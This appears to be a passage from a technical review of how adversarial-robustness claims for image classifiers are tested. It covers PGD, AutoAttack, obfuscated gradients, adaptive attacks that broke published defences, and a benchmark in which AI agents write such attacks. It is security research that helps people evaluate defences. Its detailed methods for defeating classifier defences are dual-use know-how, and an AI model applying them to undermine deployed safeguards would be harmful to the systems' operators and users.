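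$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

A value near zero means that a short attack does almost as well as a long one. During training, the value was closer to zero for XCiT-S12 than for a ResNet-50 with GELU. It was also closer to zero for ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, but much further from zero for an XCiT-S12 trained with the heavy image augmentation usual for transformers. How well short attacks work on an architecture can therefore depend on how it was trained. A ten-step PGD test would tend to overstate the robustness of the heavily augmented XCiT-S12, which was also much less robust than the other XCiT-S12 under AutoAttack (29.36% against 41.78%).

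Debenedetti and colleagues made two further checks for masked gradients on the better XCiT-S12. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily as the budget grew and reached about 0% at 16/255. Of 2,345 images on which both forms of APGD had failed, FAB fooled the model on one and Square Attack on none. The count of 2,345 doesn't match the paper's reported robust accuracy of 41.78%, which would be 2,089 of the 5,000 test images, so it may come from a different version. Either way, FAB and Square Attack added almost nothing, as on most of the convolutional networks in Croce and Hein's test.

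Singh and colleagues relied on a similar result to save time. For some of their larger experiments on transformers and ConvNeXts, they replaced AutoAttack with targeted APGD-DLR alone, at 40 iterations and three restarts. They estimated the resulting error at roughly 1 to 2%, which is smaller than any PGD error in the table above.

Their experiments also show how much an architecture's ranking can depend on its training. After 50 epochs of training from random weights with basic augmentation, ConvNeXt-T had 37.1% robust accuracy and ViT-S had 31.8%. With a convolutional first layer, ordinary pretraining, heavy augmentation and 300 epochs of training, they reached 49.5% and 48.1%, and ConvNeXt-T's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 1.4. These models are now several years old. The best result in the 2023 study was 56.3%, for a larger model, while the ImageNet models ranked in *VanillaBench* (2026)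 reach 64% at the same budget.

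## Defences that passed standard attacks and were later broken

Many published defences kept high accuracy under standard attacks, then lost nearly all of it under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. These attacks rarely needed a new search method, and PGD was usually enough once the attacker had replaced a useless gradient or a misleading loss. Adding similar attacks to the evaluation would not have exposed most of these faults, although in one case running the same attack for longer exposed most of the problem.

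### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which come in three kinds:

- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because some component has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- A stochastic gradient changes from run to run, because the defence adds randomness at test time.
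- A vanishing or exploding gradient comes from a very long computation, for instance when a defence feeds a network's output back into it many times.

For shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, so the predictions are genuine. On the backward pass, a similar function that has a derivative stands in for the troublesome component. Many defences first clean the image with some function p and then apply an ordinary classifier f. Since p(x) is usually close to x, the attacker can treat p's derivative as 1:

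$$\nabla_x f(p(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=p(x)}$$

Suppose p rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow. BPDA instead uses the gradient of f at the rounded image, which might show that brightening a certain pixel would raise the loss. With ε = 0.031, a pixel at 0.54 can move to 0.571, which rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. A pixel at 0.50 can't reach the next rounding threshold, so moving it doesn't change the rounded image.

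Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code jumps at each threshold and is constant in between. Its designers tested it with an attack built for such codes, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA replaced each jump with a ramp and reduced accuracy to 0%. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, which is lower than the 47% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding.

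For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where t is the random change that the defence makes to the image. Averaging k independent gradients divides the random error by √k, so ten of them leave about a third of it. Ten were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT left 0.0%.

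When a defence cleans images with a long computation, an attacker can use reparameterisation to search only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h always produces such an image, and searches over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the long computation.

| Defence | Kind of fault | Main technique | Accuracy left (%) |
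|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | BPDA | 0 |
| Input transformations | shattered, partly random | BPDA and EOT | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | high-confidence examples | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | EOT | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | EOT | 0 |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | BPDA | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | BPDA | 55 |

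The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner count Defense-GAN as only partly broken. A perfect version of its cleaning step would leave some adversarial examples unchanged, so in theory the defence should have failed completely. The real step is imperfect and alters some of those examples. The remaining two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

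FGSM, PGD, MIM and APGD would all have failed against thermometer encoding if they had used the encoding's own derivative. Against the randomised defences, MIM's running sum of gradients would have been a poor substitute for EOT, because it averages gradients from different points along the attack's path, while EOT averages them at a single point before each step.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they chose, lowering accuracy substantially below the original claims. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They attribute the failure of the earlier evaluations to poor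 method rather than a lack of tools.

The abstract of "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes the thirteen defences as broken "despite attempting to perform evaluations using adaptive attacks". This is slightly too generous to the papers that proposed them. According to the case studies, at least three of those papers contained no explicit adaptive analysis, and several others reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

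### A case where a simpler loss was enough

One of the thirteen defences, by Pang and colleagues, trains a network to place the images of each class near a fixed centre. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centre. The original evaluation used the negative distances to the centres as logits and ran PGD and other standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

Tramèr and colleagues first examined those logits. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap at which the cross-entropy gradient can vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The drop showed that part of the measured robustness was a numerical artefact, as in the rescaling test on the Atzmon network, but most of the robustness remained.

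They then dropped the softmax and wrote down what the classifier actually does. If g(x) is the network's output and μ_i is the centre of a wrong class i, the attacker only has to bring the image close to that centre:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|g(x+\delta) - \mu_i\big\|_2^2$$

Running this for each wrong class in turn left less than 0.5% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

More attacks on the same cross-entropy loss would probably not have revealed this, because the logits would have been just as badly scaled. Another iterative white-box attack with a different loss might well have revealed it. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise to check whether the CW loss would be enough. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it might be. On a 2020 network from the same group, APGD-DLR succeeded on nearly every image and APGD-CE on very few.

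### A case where the attack had the wrong objective

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues, assumes that noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class in the logits, adds random noise to the image many times, and rejects the image if the lead falls too far on average.

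In this made-up example, the detector rejects any image whose lead falls by more than 2:

| Image | Lead | Average lead under noise | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | accepted |
| PGD, highest loss | 20.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | rejected |
| C&W, smallest change | 0.1 | −5.0 | 5.1 | rejected |
| Matched to an ordinary image | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | accepted |

PGD and C&W both fool the classifier, but the detector catches them. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, so that label's lead over the others can fall a long way when noise is added. C&W stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the original label. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EOT, which made the wrong label more stable under noise but did not reduce the excessive confidence.

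Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD but changed its objective to matching the attacked image's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class. Every attacked image fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten, compared with 71.4% in the original paper. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, which is below the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary images.

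Adding more attacks of the same kind could have made the evaluation worse. APGD is better than PGD at raising the loss, so it would tend to produce even more confident examples for the detector to reject. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear red flags in the original results, partly because the defence's paper reported little beyond detection rates.

A second defence with detectors was broken for a similar reason. It gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, but an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class that the network predicts. One version of the loss could also rise when every detector's score went up by the same amount, which changes nothing. Targeting one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

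### A case where a longer run was enough

Another of the thirteen defences trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes. Its original evaluation covered many attacks, including BIM, PGD and MIM. Tramèr and colleagues call these three "extremely similar" and say that if one fails, the others are likely to fail too.

All three had run for ten steps of ε/10. BIM did better than PGD, which is odd, as the two differ only in their starting points. The arithmetic for short runs given earlier offers an explanation, since from a random start PGD covers only three quarters of the useful distance on average. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that none of the attacks had converged, and tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01:

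| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48 |
| PGD, step size three times larger | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7 |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5 |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated | 0 |

Ordinary PGD with better settings removed 41 of the 48 points. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which approaches from the opposite direction by starting at a distant misclassified image and following the boundary towards the original, then removed the last few. The three similar attacks in the original paper had missed this weakness because they shared the same poor settings. Any one of them, run properly, would have shown that the claim was badly wrong.

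### Indicators of a failed attack

Since a failed attack can have such different causes, it helps to look at how the search went as well as at the final accuracy. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this into six automatic tests and tied a remedy to each:

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
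| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | average the gradient |
| Silent success | the search passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | more steps or larger ones |
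| Transfer failure | the attack fools a stand-in model but not the defence | use a stand-in and a loss that include the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | change the loss |

The tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions come before the attack and need only about ten images. If either finds a problem, running the attack on thousands of images would waste time. The tests for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure examine the finished search. If they find nothing and the attack is still failing, the last test runs a new attack on another small set of images, with no limit on how much it can change each image.

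Attacks commonly found adversarial examples but failed to return them. The versions of PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. The original attack on k-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues with a discontinuous output, found adversarial examples for 23% of the images and then discarded them.

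Pintor and colleagues tested seven defences whose evaluations they expected to be unsound or wanted to check, with 100 images each. These are the accuracies under the original attack, under APGD with each of its two losses, and after applying the remedies:

| Defence | Original (%) | APGD-CE (%) | APGD-DLR (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
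| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

APGD with the better of its two losses came within 2 points of the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. On the other three, it was 12 to 50 points too high. All three have a fault in the gradient that changing the loss doesn't remove, namely jumps in the output, randomness, or a component without a derivative. (For JPEG compression, APGD couldn't attack the defence directly, so the figures come from examples computed on the undefended network.)

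Neither cross-entropy nor the DLR loss was reliable alone. Cross-entropy failed completely on defensive distillation because the defence's large logits make the loss's gradient vanish. On one detector, DLR left 68% robust accuracy, while cross-entropy left 3%. DLR divides by a difference between logits, which protects it against large logits. But on deep neural rejection, the scores of unusual images tend to be nearly equal, which makes that denominator extremely small.

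As controls, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and neither triggered any indicator. The method looks less convincing on six other models, most of them from RobustBench. For every one of these models and every loss, unconstrained APGD failed on at least two of the ten images tried, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

That is probably too strong. One of the six is the defence by Carmon and colleagues, on which the rest of AutoAttack added almost nothing to targeted APGD-DLR. An attack that fails far from the original image may still search well within 8/255 of it. The failed test is a reason to look more closely, but Pintor and colleagues did not repair these attacks and measure the difference.

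### Simple checks and the remaining use for FGSM

Several checks need no special software. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five signs, each of which shows that an attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found.

Comparing FGSM with an iterative attack such as PGD is the check that takes the least computation, since FGSM needs only one gradient per image. Many steps should do at least as well as one, so if FGSM fools more images than PGD, PGD is getting stuck or its settings are bad. FGSM fooled more images than PGD on half of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 transformer comparison. FGSM is useful for catching this problem, but adding it to a long table of attacks adds almost nothing to a claim of robustness.

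Robust accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and it should reach 0% when the attacker can make any change at all. On several of the ballot models, it didn't reach 0%. One of the thirteen defences from 2020, based on error-correcting codes, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where a ten-class classifier can't do better than guessing, or about 10%. The defence's paper cited the same curve as evidence *against* gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly as ε grew.

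Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to the code, which took a logarithm of each network's output, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm. They removed the unstable steps and switched to a loss based on logit differences, which left less than 20% accuracy at ε = 0.031, compared with the 57% originally claimed. They then targeted each class in turn, restarted the attack five times and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way, which reduced accuracy to under 5%.

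The last two checks compare gradient attacks with attacks that use no gradient from the defended model. Thermometer encoding would have failed this comparison, because adversarial examples from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Pintor and colleagues note that RobustBench now applies a similar test and flags a model when Square Attack leaves it with lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do.

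Random noise shouldn't succeed where a gradient search has failed. On a generative classifier from the 2020 study, a few thousand random tries brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. This happened because the model's randomness made it misclassify unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that an attack worked. On the ensemble whose accuracy fell from 48% to 0%, FGSM did worse than the iterative attacks, as expected, but none of the iterative attacks had converged.

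### A 2024 defence that passed AutoAttack

Defences that passed standard attacks were still being broken after AutoAttack was released. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them together. It takes a set of logits from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest logit across the layers, and returns the third-highest remaining logit for each class.

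The defence looked promising because of its AutoAttack results and because its gradients seemed sound. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the model classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared, as researchers had seen before in robust models.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports two tests that cast doubt on the defence's original evaluation. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image showed many spikes, most of which disappeared when the defence's randomness was switched off or averaged out. The second, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image is known to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to trust, and the original evaluation's attack found them only 60% of the time.

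Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then built up their own attack at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
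| Adapted APGD, 1,000 steps | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Best of both for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

A long run of plain PGD already beat AutoAttack by 8 points on one dataset and 13 on the other, which alone should have raised doubts. The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing adversarial examples on a copy of the defence without CrossMax, then testing them on the full defence. APGD did nearly as well as PGD after the same changes, so its search method was not at fault.

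These figures come from 100 images, so the 10.9% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall. The re-evaluation covers models trained with the public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed somewhat higher robustness for larger and adversarially trained versions, which they did not release.

A successful attack is conclusive only if somebody checks that it kept the total change within the limit, ε. The attackers' first version ran in several stages and mistakenly measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total could be many times larger than ε. Fort found the bug. The corrected version saves the altered images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original images and the original defence.

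### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI agents could automate them. The agents used language models to read a defence's code, write an attack and run it. Each agent had to return altered versions of 1,000 images. A defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy was less than half its ordinary accuracy.

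The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which are known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM to see whether the gradient points in a useful direction, and extend FGSM to an iterative attack. The best agent on real code in the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, respectively.

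Most of the difficulty was in getting FGSM to work. Once it did, the iterative attack nearly always worked too. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable component with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran without an error, but the search made no progress. The agent never found the right repair when the gradient was obfuscated in this way.

The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* has higher scores:

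| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken (%) | Real-world defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

These results are from 2025, and newer agents may do considerably better. But agents had already broken more than a third of the real implementations, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion no longer holds for every defence.

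The 63% that survived are not necessarily robust, because an attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with adversarial examples. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old release of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack doesn't necessarily mean the original defence is broken, since some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

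### How the broken defences were chosen

None of these studies measures how often published defences fail. The 2018 study comes closest, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined every ICLR paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, plus one detection method. But this covered only nine papers, and if these were a random sample of similar work, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 40% and 97%.

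Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defences from 2020 at random. They wanted each one to illustrate a different idea, and where they expected several to fail in the same way, they took only one. But they reported every defence they selected, including one they initially expected to survive, so they did not pick the cases after seeing the results. Pintor and colleagues deliberately used defences with known faults, which is sensible for testing a diagnostic tool but means their sample can't be used to estimate how common such faults are.

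*AutoAdvExBench* started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and could get only 46 of those to run. It also left out most variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. This omission affects what the scores mean for a new model. Both defences whose claims survived in 2018 used adversarial training, and later attacks have usually made little difference to AutoAttack's figures for such models. The high failure rates come mainly from defences that rely on something else, such as a cleaning step, randomness, a detector or an unusual way of combining networks.

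## What papers report, and why many report one attack

Papers that report a single attack usually justify the choice by the attack's strength, the compute it requires or the need to compare results with earlier work. One successful attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but supporting a claim of robustness requires attacks that would fail for different reasons.

### The two reasons in the ballot study

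Mahmood and colleagues said they developed only APGD against their ballot classifiers because it had "superior attack performance in most cases" on convolutional networks and transformers, and because running several iterative white-box attacks had little value.

They cite two works for the first reason. Croce and Hein support it well. For every loss they tried, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on most of their 43 models. The 2021 transformer comparison gives weaker support, because APGD-CE mostly tied with PGD, MIM and C&W at 0% on undefended models. It had a clear lead only on adversarially trained models, and the ballot classifiers were not adversarially trained.

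In the ballot study, APGD-CE was weaker than PGD and MIM on the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C at every budget from 8/255 upwards. APGD's record on models with ten or more classes was a poor guide to how it would perform on this two-class model with vanishing gradients.

Switching to the logit difference solved the problem for APGD. It would probably have helped PGD too, but Mahmood and colleagues left that to future work.

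The second reason relies on the 2019 checklist, in which Carlini and colleagues warn only against nearly identical attacks. For defences, they ask for "a range of sufficiently different attacks". The ballot study didn't need such a range because it claimed that the classifiers were vulnerable, and its successful attacks were enough to show that.

### Examples from 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that most papers relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it, such as FGSM. No survey of current practice seems to exist, so the papers below are only examples.

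Several papers use AutoAttack because they consider it reliable. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adopts it to keep the study focused on the effects of architecture. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several budgets, and credits it with fixed settings, diverse attacks and automatic convergence checks. The last of these is overstated, because APGD adjusts its step size to its progress but stops after 100 iterations even if the loss is still rising. Researchers still have to double the number of iterations themselves to see whether the attack fools more images, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

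Other papers use a short PGD attack for most comparisons and AutoAttack as a check. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares fine-tuning pretrained models on adversarial examples made with FGSM or with seven-step PGD. Its main results come from ten-step PGD attacks, and AutoAttack showed similar trends on two of the datasets. The average differences between the methods were below 1 percentage point, much less than the 5 to 8 points by which ten-step PGD overstated accuracy on adversarially trained ImageNet models. The comparison therefore depends on PGD's error being about the same for both methods.

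The test attack was also very similar to one of the training attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can overfit to that attack, for example by masking its gradients.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, but uses only ten-step PGD to measure the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images. It calls this attack a standard and "computationally stable" choice. An attack that takes little compute makes sense here, because the training images must be attacked as well as the test images.

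*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) reports APGD-CE alongside AutoAttack to show more about how its models respond to different gradient attacks. APGD-CE is already one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so reporting it separately can't lower the combined robust accuracy, but it shows how much the other three attacks contribute.

Some papers also still report several similar attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small comparison that students could reproduce, includes FGSM and PGD "rather than relying on a single attack". FGSM helps check whether PGD is working, but it adds almost no evidence of robustness.

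*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the paper on the Sabre defence for reporting several nearly identical attacks instead of strong adaptive ones. The reported results still showed that PGD was not working properly, because accuracy was higher after 100 iterations of PGD than after one step of FGSM. According to the critique, fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

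### What the attacks cost

We can estimate an attack's cost by counting passes through the network. PGD and APGD need one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The estimate for FAB assumes one more forward pass per iteration to check the new label. These are the costs for an image that survives every attack:

| Attack | Calculation | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 × 2 | 20 |
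| PGD, 50 steps, ten starts | 10 × 50 × 2 | 1,000 |
| APGD-CE | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 9 × 100 × 2 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 × 3 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack | sum of the last four | 9,700 |

On such an image, AutoAttack needs nearly 50 times as many passes as APGD-CE. The difference is smaller over a whole test set, because each attack only has to run on images that survived the earlier ones. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 of 10,000 images correctly before any attack. Croce and Hein's results give these approximate costs:

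| Attack, in order | Images still to attack | Passes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 8,714 | 1.7 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 4,475 | 8.1 |
| Targeted FAB | about 4,415 | 11.9 |
| Square Attack | about 4,415 | 22.1 |
| Total | | 43.8 |

This is about 25 times the computation of APGD-CE alone, and roughly half of what running every attack on all 8,714 images would take. Square Attack takes a smaller share of the running time than of the passes, because it uses only forward passes, which are usually faster than backward ones.

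If APGD-CE fools an undefended model on every image, AutoAttack doesn't need to run its other attacks, so it takes no more compute than APGD-CE alone. AutoAttack needs a lot of compute only when a model appears robust, which is also when the extra evidence is most useful. Croce and Hein add that it used about as much compute as the original evaluations they re-examined did on average.

Some researchers still lack the computing resources for the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives this as its reason for testing a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images with 40 steps instead of 100, which cuts APGD's computation to a tenth. Its figures are roughly 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, which the paper attributes to the reduced settings. However, part of the difference may be due to chance, because accuracy on a random quarter of the test set can differ from accuracy on the whole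 set by up to about 1.7 points when accuracy is near 50%.

Using a better single attack is another way to save computation. Liu and colleagues report that their attack, SDM, takes 15% to 20% as much computation as AutoAttack and is only 0.25 percentage points weaker on average. However, they were testing their own method, and an average can hide a serious failure on one model. They also replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, which made the set 0.41 points stronger on average. The modified set takes more computation than SDM alone, but it keeps FAB and Square Attack as protection in case SDM fails badly on a model.

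### Comparability and space

AutoAttack also makes a result easy to compare with others. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. A researcher who runs the same attacks on the same data at the same budget can compare a new model with the models ranked there without attacking those again. Running a stronger attack on only the new model would make the comparison unfair.

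Comparisons can mislead when a paper reports its baseline incorrectly. According to the critique of Sabre, the Sabre paper reported an accuracy of 30% at ε = 0.3 for adversarial training with PGD, when the correct figure was above 90%. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defence's accuracy with that of older defences under the strongest known attacks.

Differences in attack settings can also make a comparison unreliable. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to an attack's configuration and implementation. Two papers can therefore both report "PGD accuracy" but measure rather different things.

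*Adversarial Frontiers* objects that testing at one fixed ε is brittle, since a model's result at one ε may poorly predict its results at others. A paper can address this by reporting results at the leaderboard's ε for comparison and at a few other values.

Limited space is a weaker reason for reporting only one attack, because the results of four attacks fit in one row of a table. Carlini and colleagues suggest that researchers use any space they save by omitting near-duplicate attacks to explain how they applied their attacks.

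### Reporting one number after trying several attacks

A failed attack doesn't show why it failed. Raising the budget can expose a broken search, as it did on the ballot models, but an attack that is weak rather than broken can still pass this check, because almost any working search succeeds when it can make very large changes. Ten-step PGD could reduce accuracy to 0% at a large budget and still overstate robust accuracy by several points at the budget the claim covers.

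A single number in a table may combine the results of several attacks, or come from the strongest one after the others added nothing. For a deterministic classifier, reporting only the lowest robust accuracy is legitimate, although reporting only the most striking of several results would be misleading in many kinds of research. Every successful attack finds a real adversarial example, so each attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the closest to it.

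The paper still has to describe the other attacks. One sentence is often enough, such as "Square Attack with 5,000 queries fooled the model on no further images." Without it, readers can't tell whether the other attacks found nothing new or were never run.

### Showing that an undefended model is vulnerable

To show that an ordinary ten-class image classifier is vulnerable at ε = 8/255, a researcher could sensibly run APGD-DLR once, with 100 iterations on 1,000 correctly classified images. The run takes at most 200,000 passes, and the DLR loss avoids the vanishing gradients that very confident networks can produce. A success counts only if a separate check confirms that the predicted label changed and that no pixel value changed by more than ε.

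If the attack fools 970 images, the model is vulnerable, and it doesn't matter whether MIM would have fooled 975. If it fools only a few, the researcher should look for zero gradients and try the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack before drawing a conclusion. The report needs to give the loss, ε, the number of iterations, restarts and images, and how the images were chosen.

A low success rate can be enough to show a serious problem. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a two-candidate election with a 2-point margin, in which 12% of voters leave the race blank. The shares they print leave 7% of the ballots unaccounted for, so the calculation here starts from 45% and 43%. An attacker adds a disguised mark for the trailing candidate to every ballot, and the scanner's classifier reads 10% of these as votes:

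- The trailing candidate gains a tenth of the blank ballots, or 1.2 points, and reaches 44.2%.
- A tenth of the leading candidate's ballots now appear to contain two votes. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the candidate loses 0.1 × 0.3 × 45 = 1.35 points and falls to 43.65%.

The result of the election changes even though the classifier has 90% robust accuracy on the altered marks.

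Most iterative attacks reduce the accuracy of undefended models to nearly 0% at the usual perturbation budgets, as in the transformer comparison. A researcher comparing two such models therefore needs smaller budgets and the same images for both.

### Claiming robustness for an adversarially trained model

For an adversarially trained ten-class model on CIFAR-10, the researcher should run the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. It usually lowers the measured accuracy only slightly more than targeted APGD-DLR alone, but its other attacks help on the occasional model where targeted APGD-DLR does badly. During development, targeted APGD-DLR on a fixed sample is enough to compare versions of the model.

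The next step is to check whether the search had enough iterations. The researcher can run targeted APGD-DLR again, with 200 iterations, on 500 images that survived every attack, which takes at most 1.8 million passes. This has to be a new run planned for 200 iterations rather than a continuation of the old one. If 44% of the test set had survived and the new run fools 5 of the 500 images, the 44% figure is probably at least 0.4 points too high.

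Any component beyond adversarial training, such as a cleaning step or a detector, also calls for an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their attacks by reading the defence's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, then tested those hypotheses before building the final attack.

The main result to report is the combined robust accuracy, along with the ordinary accuracy, the result for each attack and the outcome of the iteration check. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single model, the researcher should also train several models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) averages results over three random seeds. For one method, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 40.23%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points between seeds. If two methods' results varied that much between training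 runs, a difference of 0.2 points would be little evidence that one method was more robust.

### Claiming robustness for a two-class model

Unmodified AutoAttack can't run on a two-class model because the DLR loss is undefined for two classes. The main attack should instead be APGD with the logit difference as its loss. With only one wrong class to target, the researcher can use the saved computation for ten random starts, which take 2,000 passes per image.

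Adding cross-entropy provides little diversity here, because with two classes the two losses rise together. FAB and Square Attack are more useful additions. Square Attack should use the logits rather than the probabilities, which may have rounded to exactly 1 and 0, so that the search can't detect improvement. The researcher should also count zero gradients and run the attacks with perturbation budgets large enough to bring accuracy to 0%.

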